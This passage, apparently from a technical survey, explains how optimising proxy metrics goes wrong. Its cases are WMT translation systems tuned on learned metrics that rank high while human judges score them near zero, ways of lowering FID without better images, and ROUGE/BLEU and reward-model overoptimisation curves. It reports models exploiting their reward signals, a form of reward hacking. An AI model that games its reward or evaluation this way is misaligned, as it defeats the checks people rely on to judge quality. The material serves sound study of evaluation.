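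Laniqo, a system that uses minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation, had the second-highest XCOMET score for Czech, 0.608, but human judges gave it only 66.1. Its scores from both versions of GEMBA were also far below Gemini's, so it was well down the automatic ranking, which combines the metrics.

### Why Egyptian Arabic went so wrong

The four systems at the top of the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic all had human scores below 4 out of 100. The most likely cause is that they wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world, instead of the Egyptian Arabic the task asked for. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to do this. They add that metrics that work without a reference translation would probably fail to detect the error, because they usually receive no information about the target language.

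The organisers make this point about systems in general and do not name Shy-hunyuan-MT, but its scores fit the explanation. In the table, lower is better for MetricX and higher is better in every other column.

| System | Human score | XCOMET | MetricX | CometKiwi | GEMBA (GPT-4.1) | GEMBA (Command A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 0.265 | 7.8 | 0.534 | 84.1 | 78.4 |
| Command A | 74.0 | 0.238 | 8.5 | 0.533 | 80.0 | 75.8 |
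| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 0.267 | 7.6 | 0.552 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| Algharb | 3.2 | 0.328 | 6.5 | 0.645 | 73.9 | 80.0 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 0.388 | 5.7 | 0.658 | 75.0 | 76.3 |

All three trained metrics rated the two systems with near-zero human scores above the three that people liked. XCOMET and MetricX did so even though they had a human reference. The GEMBA prompt names the target language, and with this prompt GPT-4.1 put the five systems in roughly the right order. GPT-4.1 may have favoured its own translations, but it also rated Command A and Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT. Naming the language did not help Command A as much, since it gave Algharb its highest score.

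The human scores are unlikely to be due to chance. The three annotators' scores for Egyptian Arabic had a correlation of 0.96 on the passages they all rated. They marked fewer than two errors per passage on average but gave many systems scores near zero, perhaps because they objected to the whole text rather than to particular words.

A system could fail this way without being trained on metrics. AyaExpanse-8B, a general language model that the organisers prompted themselves, had a human score of 2.0 and a mediocre automatic rank of 9.7. Shy-hunyuan-MT probably scored low with human judges because it used the wrong variety of Arabic. Its training on metrics may help to explain why it came first in the automatic ranking rather than in the middle.

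For two languages, Bhojpuri and Maasai, the automatic ranking used only chrF++. In Bhojpuri, Shy-hunyuan-MT did poorly on both measures, with an automatic rank of 11.5 and a human score of 1.7. In Maasai, it came first on chrF++ but had a human score of 4.8, about half of Gemini's 9.8, though even the human translation scored only 9.6. The Maasai result is little evidence about learned metrics, which weren't used in that ranking.

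### The automatic ranking as a cutoff

The organisers lacked the resources to have people judge every system, so they used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 for each language pair. They took the eight highest-ranked constrained systems first, then filled the remaining places with the next highest-ranked systems, constrained or not. For the systems not chosen, the automatic rank became the official result.

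A team that raised its metrics therefore also improved its chances of reaching the human judges, as in the URGENT speech challenge. Good systems could also miss the cutoff. In Egyptian Arabic, human judges gave Command A 74.0, the second-best score for a machine system, but it came only 15th in the automatic ranking, with 8.3 (lower is better). The top four systems in that ranking scored below 4 and also went through to the human judges. AyaExpanse-32B, just behind Command A with 8.4, did not. With a slightly worse automatic score, Command A would have been excluded too.

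The cutoff also weakens the correlation between automatic scores and human judgement through range restriction, because people saw mostly systems with high scores.

Kocmi and colleagues released the automatic results with a warning that some teams had optimised their systems for the metrics in the ranking. The ranking combined several metrics to limit the effect, but Kocmi and colleagues noted that learned metrics correlate strongly with one another and that teams may also have used language-model judges as rewards. They published the ranking to help teams write their papers, and said the human results would replace it wherever both existed.

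### What changed in 2026

The WMT26 (2026) task description removed the cutoff. The organisers said people would judge all main submissions except broken outliers, but reserved the right to drop the weakest unconstrained systems if there were too many. They also decided not to publish a preliminary ranking based on metrics.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) came close to a direct test of using metrics to select translations. The team wanted substitute references for language pairs that had no human ones. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents under various prompts, then used metrics to pick one of up to 26 candidates for each document. They entered the selected translations in the competition and analysed the human ratings once the organisers released them.

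Their first selector combined each candidate's rank on MetricX and on CometKiwi. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the selected documents as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms, where it had mistaken Indonesian for Malay. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. For Belarusian the number was 63, mostly Ukrainian. The metrics had rated fluent text in a neighbouring language above correct translations, much as they seem to have done with Arabic the year before.

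To prevent this, Kanojia and colleagues subtracted a penalty from any candidate that appeared to be in the wrong language:

adjusted score = score − 3 × the program's confidence that it has identified the language correctly

Here the score is measured in standard deviations among the candidates for the same document. The penalty reduced the number of flagged documents to zero and raised the average error predicted by MetricX by only 0.05 points. Without it, 162 documents would have been in the wrong language.

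The final selector used this penalty and MetricX, and used other measures only to break near-ties and make a few repairs. Fixing the language did not make the selection reliable. Human judges gave the selected translations an average of 81.4 points when they came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, within about 2 points of each of the six strongest systems in the competition. When the translations came from one of the smaller open models, the average was 65.2, which was 14 to 17 points behind all six. Gemini's own competition entry scored 82.8 on the documents in the first group and 82.5 on those in the second, so the second group was not harder to translate.

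MetricX gave its best average score to TranslateGemma, an open translation model from Google, and rated another open translation model, HY-MT1.5, only slightly below the two large general models. Each model's human scores here cover the documents for which the selector chose its translation.

| Source of the translation | Average MetricX of all its candidates (lower is better) | Human score when selected |
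|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |

Kanojia and colleagues point out that some of the models may have been tuned on the same family of metrics used to select their translations. This could explain the pattern, but they did not test that explanation. MetricX did not favour open models in general, since it correctly gave three other open models much worse scores.

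The selection may have improved the metric score while lowering the human one. Selecting among all the candidates gave an average MetricX of 4.01, better than the 4.49 that the best single closed system would have had. But Kanojia and colleagues estimate that keeping a GPT-5.5 or Gemini translation every time would have earned about 81 points from human judges, compared with 76 for the selected translations. They offer this only as a rough guide, because it assumes that the small gap to Gemini on the first group of documents would have been the same on the second.

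The selected translations were still useful as references. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF, a relative of chrF++, on passages that also had a human translation. The rank correlation with the human judges was 0.83 using the selected translations as references and 0.82 using the human ones. But GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of the selected references, ranked first by chrF against those references and eighth with the judges.

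### Reranking with language-model judges

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) at the University of Amsterdam tested whether language models would be better at choosing among candidate translations. They took about 200 source passages each for English to Chinese and English to Russian from the 2025 competition. For each passage, they randomly drew eight translations by different systems and checked how often each method picked the one people had rated highest. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

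The learned metrics, which included versions of CometKiwi and MetricX, succeeded 14% to 18% of the time in Chinese and 11% to 18% in Russian. The researchers then had language models compare the candidates in pairs, showing each pair in both orders because order can affect a model's choice. They selected the candidate with the most wins minus losses. This method succeeded 14% to 22% of the time in Chinese and 28% to 37% in Russian.

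Some of the metrics' apparent failure is due to noise in the human ratings. In the 2025 evaluation, the correlation between annotators was 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, so even an excellent judge would often have missed the top-rated translation. But noise cannot explain the judges' clear lead in Russian, where both methods were compared against the same ratings.

The Amsterdam team's 2026 entry, which used pairwise voting, was among the six strongest systems in the analysis by Kanojia and colleagues. We cannot tell from this result how much the voting helped, because the candidate translations came from two strong models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

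Tencent's translation researchers now evaluate their systems mainly with language-model judges. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) cites results from a separate WMT26 competition for metrics. XCOMET-XXL, which was part of Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward the year before, had an average agreement with human judges of 0.681, compared with 0.746 for the much simpler chrF and about 0.83 for the best language-model judges.

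## Image generation and the Fréchet Inception Distance

An image generator usually has no single right answer to match. A program that draws dogs succeeds with any convincing dog, so researchers compare a large set of its images with a large set of real photographs. They want to measure how realistic and varied the images look to people. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It measures the distance between the two sets, so lower is better. Because FID compares whole sets, a developer can lower it by changing the mix of images without improving any of them.

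### How FID works

A program passes each image through Inception-v3, a neural network that Google researchers trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of a dataset called ImageNet. It ignores the network's final answer and keeps the embedding from the layer just before it, a list of 2,048 numbers. It then compares the embeddings of the real images (r) with those of the generated ones (g):

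FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

μ is the mean, which lists the average of each of the 2,048 numbers over the whole set. Σ is the covariance matrix, a 2,048 × 2,048 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and the other entries show how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. The formula treats both sets of embeddings as normal distributions, so differences that leave the means and covariances unchanged do not affect FID.

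With only one number per image, the formula becomes (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the number is 1 if a portrait includes a bow tie and 0 if it doesn't, and that 20% of real portraits and 10% of generated ones include one. The real portraits then have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the generated ones 0.1 and 0.3:

FID = (0.2 − 0.1)² + (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.02

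A generator that never drew bow ties would get an FID of 0.20, ten times as high, so FID does respond to missing variety. But a developer can also lower FID by discarding portraits, without improving the ones that remain. If 100 of 1,000 generated portraits have a bow tie, discarding 500 of the other 900 raises the share with bow ties to 20% and lowers FID to 0.

FID also depends on the number of images and the copy of Inception-v3 used to compute it. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured an FID of 5.30 for one face generator, using 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. The same generator got 11.65 with 5,000 of each, and 3.69 with a copy of Inception-v3 from a different software library.

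### Lowering FID without changing an image

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first looked at which parts of an image affect FID most. In FFHQ, a dataset of 70,000 photographs of faces, they were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so the network's response to a portrait depends heavily on objects such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards.

They then tested whether matching such objects was enough to lower FID, using images from Nvidia's generator StyleGAN2. They recorded the ImageNet class to which Inception-v3 gave the highest probability for each image, and discarded generated images until each class was as common among them as among the real images. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets.

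A second experiment optimised FID more strongly. For four of the datasets, the researchers generated 250,000 images and gave each one a weight, adjusted to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 images at random, allowing repeats, with the weights as probabilities. They used smaller sets for the dogs. To check the result, they calculated the same distance with embeddings from three other networks. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, while CLIP learned to match images with captions and was not trained on ImageNet. The third network, SwAV, is not in the table. It was not trained to classify ImageNet images, and its distance fell by 6% to 17%.

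| Dataset | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −37.0% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −41.8% | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −33.1% | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −38.5% | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −17.1% | −4.9% |

The researchers saw no clear improvement in the images, though a 60% reduction in FID that reflected better image quality would be a major advance and easy to see. Face images with the largest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the smallest. The small drop in the CLIP distance is consistent with a slight real improvement, but most of the reduction in FID seems to come from matching ImageNet classes. The ResNet-50 distance fell by about a third in most cases, even though ResNet-50 was not used in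 the selection. It is a poor held-out check because it learned the same classes as Inception-v3.

### FastGAN and StyleGAN2

The same thing can happen by accident. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real, while training the discriminator to tell generated images from real ones. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer et al., 2021) built the discriminator on a network already trained on ImageNet, and FID improved greatly.

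Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained a generator called FastGAN in this way on FFHQ and compared it with StyleGAN2 at roughly the same FID and similar variety. FastGAN's faces were distorted more often, and its CLIP distance was much worse. The researchers believe that the discriminator passed on information about ImageNet classes, which led the generator to reproduce the details that affect FID. They did not test this explanation directly.

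Participants in the human preference study in *Projected GANs Converge Faster* also preferred StyleGAN2 on faces. On FFHQ, a version of StyleGAN2 got 32% of the votes for realism and Projected GAN got 5%, with most of the rest going to real photographs. But across all ten datasets, Projected GAN got 25%, the StyleGAN2 version 15%, and FastGAN with an ordinary discriminator 6%. Training with an ImageNet network therefore improved images in general, even though it made FID misleading for faces.

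Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for spotting failed training runs and tracking the progress of a single run. They advise more caution when comparing generators with different designs or training methods, because one may happen to reproduce ImageNet-like details better.

### Training directly on the Fréchet distance

For years, developers lowered FID only indirectly, by trying out designs and keeping those with better scores. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) turned FID into a loss function. A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, but computing gradients through that many at every training step is impractical. A normal training batch has at most 1,024 images, too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows. When the researchers calculated FID from single batches, training worsened the FID of the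 pMF-B generator from 3.31 to 3.84.

Their solution was to keep running averages of the embeddings and of the products of their entries, which together give the mean and the covariance matrix. The averages start from 50,000 generated images, and each batch then changes them slightly:

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × batch average

The program calculates FID from the running averages but computes gradients only through the current batch. This lowered pMF-B's FID to 0.81. With larger generators and longer training, the lowest FID was 0.72.

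The method works with embeddings from any network, so the researchers also trained versions of pMF-B using several newer networks. The table gives each version's FID and the ratio of its CLIP distance to that of real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training set. The researchers did not use CLIP to train any of these versions.

| Network used in training | FID | CLIP distance (real photographs = 1) |
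|---|---|---|
| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 23.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.8 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.2 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.8 |

Training on Inception-v3 cut FID by three quarters but the CLIP distance by only a tenth. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP made FID worse than before, yet reduced the CLIP distance much more. The CLIP distance may favour SigLIP, because both CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. Yang and colleagues judged from sample images, without a blind test, that the versions trained on newer networks produced better-formed objects than the version with the lowest FID.

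The researchers ran a blind test of the combined version in the last row on three families of generators. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes on pairs of image grids, some comparing a trained generator with its original and others comparing a generator with real photographs. In all three families, the voters preferred the trained generator to the original. Optimising a Fréchet distance directly can therefore improve images as well as the score, at least when the distance covers several networks. The researchers also thought that pMF-B looked better after training on Inception-v3 alone, though by less than the score suggested.

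### More pressure on the same score

Yang and colleagues then deliberately overdid the optimisation. They trained pMF-B on FID and the Inception Score at 100 times the usual learning rate. The Inception Score is an older measure that is high when Inception-v3 classifies the images confidently and they cover many classes. FID still improved, from the original 3.31 to 2.09, but the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. The average distance over six networks, again relative to real photographs, rose from 13.7 to 50.7.

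Simpler changes can also exploit FID. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left pMF-B unchanged and optimised a single pattern of noise to add to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. During ordinary training of another generator, JiT-B, on Inception-v3, they also found that the Inception distance fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000 while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%.

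As a remedy, Gao and colleagues train an extra network alongside the generator to detect differences that the fixed networks miss. On JiT-B, this reduced the average distance over three held-out networks from 8.45 to 6.03 times that of real photographs, which is still a large gap.

Optimising for FID can improve it much more than distances measured with other networks, even when the generator itself does not change. In *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to choose the order in which a generator fills in the patches of an image. The reward was based on each image's effect on FID. FID fell by 32%, from 4.09 to 2.78, but the average relative distance over five other networks fell by only 3%, from 13.69 to 13.28.

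Held-out distances do not always move in the same direction. In *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained only the decoder, which turns a generator's internal code into pixels. For the VAR-d24 generator, FID fell from 2.11 to 1.24. Of three held-out distances, CLIP's fell by 25% and DINOv2's by 20%, but ConvNeXt's rose by 18%. We cannot tell from these numbers alone how much better the images looked.

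Some developers have stopped aiming for the lowest FID. In *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder*, Yue, Jia and colleagues (2026) reported scores for the versions of their generator whose images looked best. Running the generator for more than four steps on ImageNet lowered FID to 3.9 and sharpened edges, but could make objects more abstract.

### The choice of real images

FID can also move in the wrong direction when nobody is optimising it. Lee and Pak (2026) tested this in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which creates an image by removing noise in steps. They varied the number of steps from 15 to 50 and calculated FID against six sets of reference images. Images made with more steps generally scored higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences.

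As the images improved, FID fell on the two face datasets, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but rose on ImageNet and on two varied collections of photographs, COCO and Flickr30K. It showed no clear trend on the sixth dataset, MJHQ-30K. A developer who chose the number of steps by FID on COCO would therefore tend to pick a number that produced worse images.

To find the reason, Lee and Pak measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of the real variety that the generated images cover. FID followed precision more closely on the faces and recall more closely on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30K. So if extra steps make images more realistic but less varied, FID can improve on a narrow dataset and get worse on a broad one. Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 did not remove this dependence on the dataset.

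The study used one generator, which may suit some subjects better than others, and a learned score instead of human judges. The researchers' simple mathematical model of the effect explains why FID responds more strongly to quality on some datasets than on others, but not why the direction of the response changes.

### Scores better than those of real photographs

FID on ImageNet normally compares generated images with the training set. Yang and colleagues found that 50,000 real photographs from the validation set have an FID of 1.68 when measured this way. Several generators had already scored better without training directly on FID, including RAE-XL at 1.16. Yet people can still tell generated images from real ones. In the blind test, the generator that did best against real photographs was pMF-H, a larger relative of pMF-B with an FID of 0.77 after training, and people still preferred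 the photographs.

Real photographs score above 0 because any finite sample differs somewhat from the training set. Unlike the validation photographs, pMF-H's images were adjusted during training to reduce this difference. Its FID of 0.77 shows that the mean and covariance of its images' embeddings are closer to those of the training set than the mean and covariance of the photographs' embeddings are. This is an achievement, since a generator that left out many kinds of object would be unlikely to score so low.

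But a low FID does not mean that the images are more realistic than photographs. A list that strictly alternates heads and tails has exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, which a fair coin produces only about 8% of the time. The list is closer to the expected share of heads than most real sequences are, but its pattern is obviously not random. A low FID also does not show that the images are new, because a program that returned random training photographs would get one too.

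Other networks still show a difference. After training, pMF-H's distance was 1.89 times that of the validation photographs, averaged over all six networks. Even an average of 1 would not prove that the generated images match real photographs, because every network discards some information that people may notice.

FID is also a poor guide to which generator is better once it falls below 1.68, the level of real photographs. Yang and colleagues note that pMF-B, with an FID of 0.81, does not necessarily produce better-looking images than generators with an FID between 1.0 and 1.5. But falling below 1.68 does not mean that training has made a generator worse, since all the generators that people preferred after training had started above that level and ended below it.

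## How far resemblance to a reference answer can be pushed as a reward

When developers train a language model to summarise texts or answer requests, they can reward it for output that is similar to a reference answer written by a person or a stronger model. This reward is easy to compute, and it is meant to measure how good the output is for the person who asked for it. Researchers have measured that quality at many levels of optimisation pressure, for both similarity scores and the learned scores used as alternatives, so we can see roughly where the gains slow down and where they turn into losses.

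### What ROUGE and BLEU count

BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *Bleu* (2002), starts from the share of a candidate's single words that also occur in the reference. It calculates the same share for runs of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are these four shares, then

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The brevity penalty is 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference. If it is shorter, the penalty is exp(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the candidate and r the number in the reference, so a candidate half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score.

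ROUGE measures overlap relative to the reference rather than the candidate. ROUGE-1, the simplest version in *ROUGE* (2004), is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the candidate.

Suppose the reference summary of a news story is "The tenant sued the landlord over the broken heating". The first summary in the table reverses who sued whom, and the second is correct.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
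|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The landlord sued the tenant over the broken heating" | 1.00 | 9/9 | 6/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0.43 |
| "The tenant took her landlord to court over her broken heating" | 0.67 | 6/11 | 2/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

The false summary gets a perfect ROUGE-1 because it has exactly the same words as the reference. The correct one gets a BLEU of 0 because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Most programs replace such zeros with small values, but the correct summary would still score well below the false one.

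### Selecting summaries by ROUGE

Researchers had used ROUGE as a reward for several years before *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared it with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. ROUGE scores barely indicated which individual summaries people liked. They had been better for ranking whole systems, but reinforcement learning depends on the scores of individual summaries.

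A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when ROUGE is optimised harder and harder. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they used Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had added. They also trained reward models, which are language models that learn from people's choices between pairs of summaries to give higher scores to the kind people prefer, and which don't need a reference summary.

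The researchers then tested best-of-n selection, which generates n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. They took up to 2,048 summaries from one language model, scored them with ROUGE and with each of three reward models, and asked people to compare the selected summaries with the posters' own. With ROUGE, people's preference for the selected summaries peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then seemed to fall faster.

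ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from ordinary models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from a model trained with human feedback. Closer pairs are harder to judge, but the reward models still matched people's choices 62% of the time. One likely reason is that people preferred the trained model's summaries to the references, so being more similar to a reference no longer made a summary better.

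The reward models nearly always scored a correct summary above one with the roles reversed, whereas ROUGE-1 scores the two the same, but they were biased towards long summaries. When the researchers optimised language models more and more strongly against an early reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

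### Pressure as distance from the original model

A larger n means more pressure, but reinforcement learning has no n. To cover both methods, researchers measure how far optimisation has moved the model's outputs from those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(new probability / old probability)

The average is over the optimised model's outputs. If optimisation has changed nothing, KL is 0. If a program accepts only the best tenth of the original model's outputs, each accepted output becomes ten times as likely, and KL is ln 10, or about 2.3. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that, in general, restricting outputs to a subset gives a KL equal to minus the natural logarithm of the subset's original probability. A cutoff that 2.3% of outputs pass, as in the worked example with normal distributions, therefore gives a KL of about 3.8.

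For best-of-n selection, the usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, give each output a rank u, the share of the original model's outputs that score no higher. Ranks of random outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Keeping the best of n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, so KL is the average of ln n + (n − 1) × ln u over the kept outputs. For those outputs, ln u averages −1/n, so KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100, this is 4.6 − 1.0, or about 3.6, close to the KL of the 2.3% cutoff. Each tenfold increase in n after that adds about 2.3.

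Stiennon and colleagues and many later researchers treated this formula as the exact KL distance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 for n = 100 and grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above fails here because many of the candidates are identical.

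The formula is nearly exact when repeated outputs are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 100 and no output more likely than one in a million, the error is at most about 0.02. Paragraph-length answers often meet this condition, but one-word answers don't. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of distance.

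### The fitted curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used this distance to fit equations to the rise and fall of the target. Collecting human ratings at so many levels of optimisation would have been too expensive, so their target was the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

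With d as the square root of KL, these equations fitted the gain in the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

In the first equation, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β is how quickly the gain per unit shrinks as d grows. The total gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and falls back to zero at twice that distance. In the equation for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and α is the gain per unit of distance at d = 1 rather than at the start, because the equation has an infinite slope at zero and probably does not hold there.

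The next table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

| n | KL | d | Gain in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, the target peaks when n is about 1,400. The best of 60,000 answers is slightly worse than the best of 100, though it takes 600 times as many samples. The researchers tested their equation in a similar way. They chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 before running an experiment up to n = 60,000, so the form was a prediction for the larger values of n.

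Larger reward models had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for reward models of every size. The paper attributes β mainly to the reward model's unreliable scores for answers unlike those in its training data. The larger language model gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but both peaked at about the same distance.

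KL cannot be used to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same gain, and some of that movement has nothing to do with the reward. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the target and found that this curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. All these equations describe learned preferences rather than ROUGE or BLEU. ROUGE's curve also had a peak in the 2020 experiment, but its α and β would have to be measured separately.

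### How much preference data can support

The 2022 equations take the reward model as given. Its researchers varied the number of comparisons used to train it, but found no clean rule for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model the target is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain is limited by

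gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the largest KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies even to a perfect score. With a KL of 3.6, it allows a gain of 2.7 standard deviations, slightly more than the 2.5 that the best of 100 normal draws achieves on average. The second applies because even a perfect way to train a reward model cannot identify good answers without enough comparisons.

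Only the smaller limit matters, so the allowed distance should grow roughly with ln(pM). A developer who allows less distance than this misses some improvement. Allowing more brings no further gain that the comparisons can support, and may do harm because the reward model being optimised is imperfect.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest model size, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because ln M alone explained 99.0% and fit slightly better in two tests with noisy labels.

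In either form, extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion.

The new law is compatible with the 2022 equations because it describes how high the peak can be, while they describe the rise to the peak and the fall after it. The bound levels off but never turns down, so it does not predict how much damage excessive optimisation does. Both studies used a gold model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model rather than training one on the reward.

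### BLEU as a reward that worked

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU can work well as a reward for general requests, although the 2020 results had made it look like a poor choice. The paper first compared BLEU scores with users' choices between two answers to each of 889 prompts. With references from five language models, the answer users chose had the higher BLEU 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models matched users' choices about 76% to 78% of the time, and always picking the longer answer matched them 65.1% of the time.

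They then trained versions of three models with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, using either BLEU or a reward model with 8 billion parameters to provide the reward. They also trained a version to imitate the references directly, and trained two of the models with random rewards. The table shows average results on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
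|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved on the starting model in every case and came close to training with the reward model, although it scored 2.4 points lower on the smallest Qwen model. It also did better than training with the reward model in an automatic check of factual claims on two of three sets of questions.

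The human evidence is more limited. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%. Because these figures include ties, the second annotator may have slightly preferred the other model. The test is good evidence that quality did not collapse, but it could easily have missed a small difference.

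Good references were probably one of several conditions that helped. In the meta-evaluation, single references from strong models such as GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement with users, while those from a very small model gave 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer answer. References much longer than the answers also lowered agreement. Chang and colleagues found BLEU weakest on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

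The Qwen models could also follow requests to some extent from the start, while Llama first needed training on 50,000 examples. BLEU therefore mostly had to distinguish the better of several reasonable answers. The model could not copy the reference because it never saw it while writing. Across thousands of different prompts, the most reliable ways to share more words with an unseen reference are probably to get the facts right and to use a suitable format and length, which also make an answer better.

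Finally, training was short, with a single pass through 5,000 prompts chosen because the starting model's answers had scored lowest on BLEU. Chang and colleagues did not report how the target changed as the model moved further from the original, so their result may lie on the rising part of a curve that would later peak. Stiennon and colleagues looked for the peak, using up to 2,048 candidates per post and references that a good model could surpass. The two studies are therefore consistent, and neither shows how far BLEU could be pushed with excellent references.

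### Model judges that accept almost nothing

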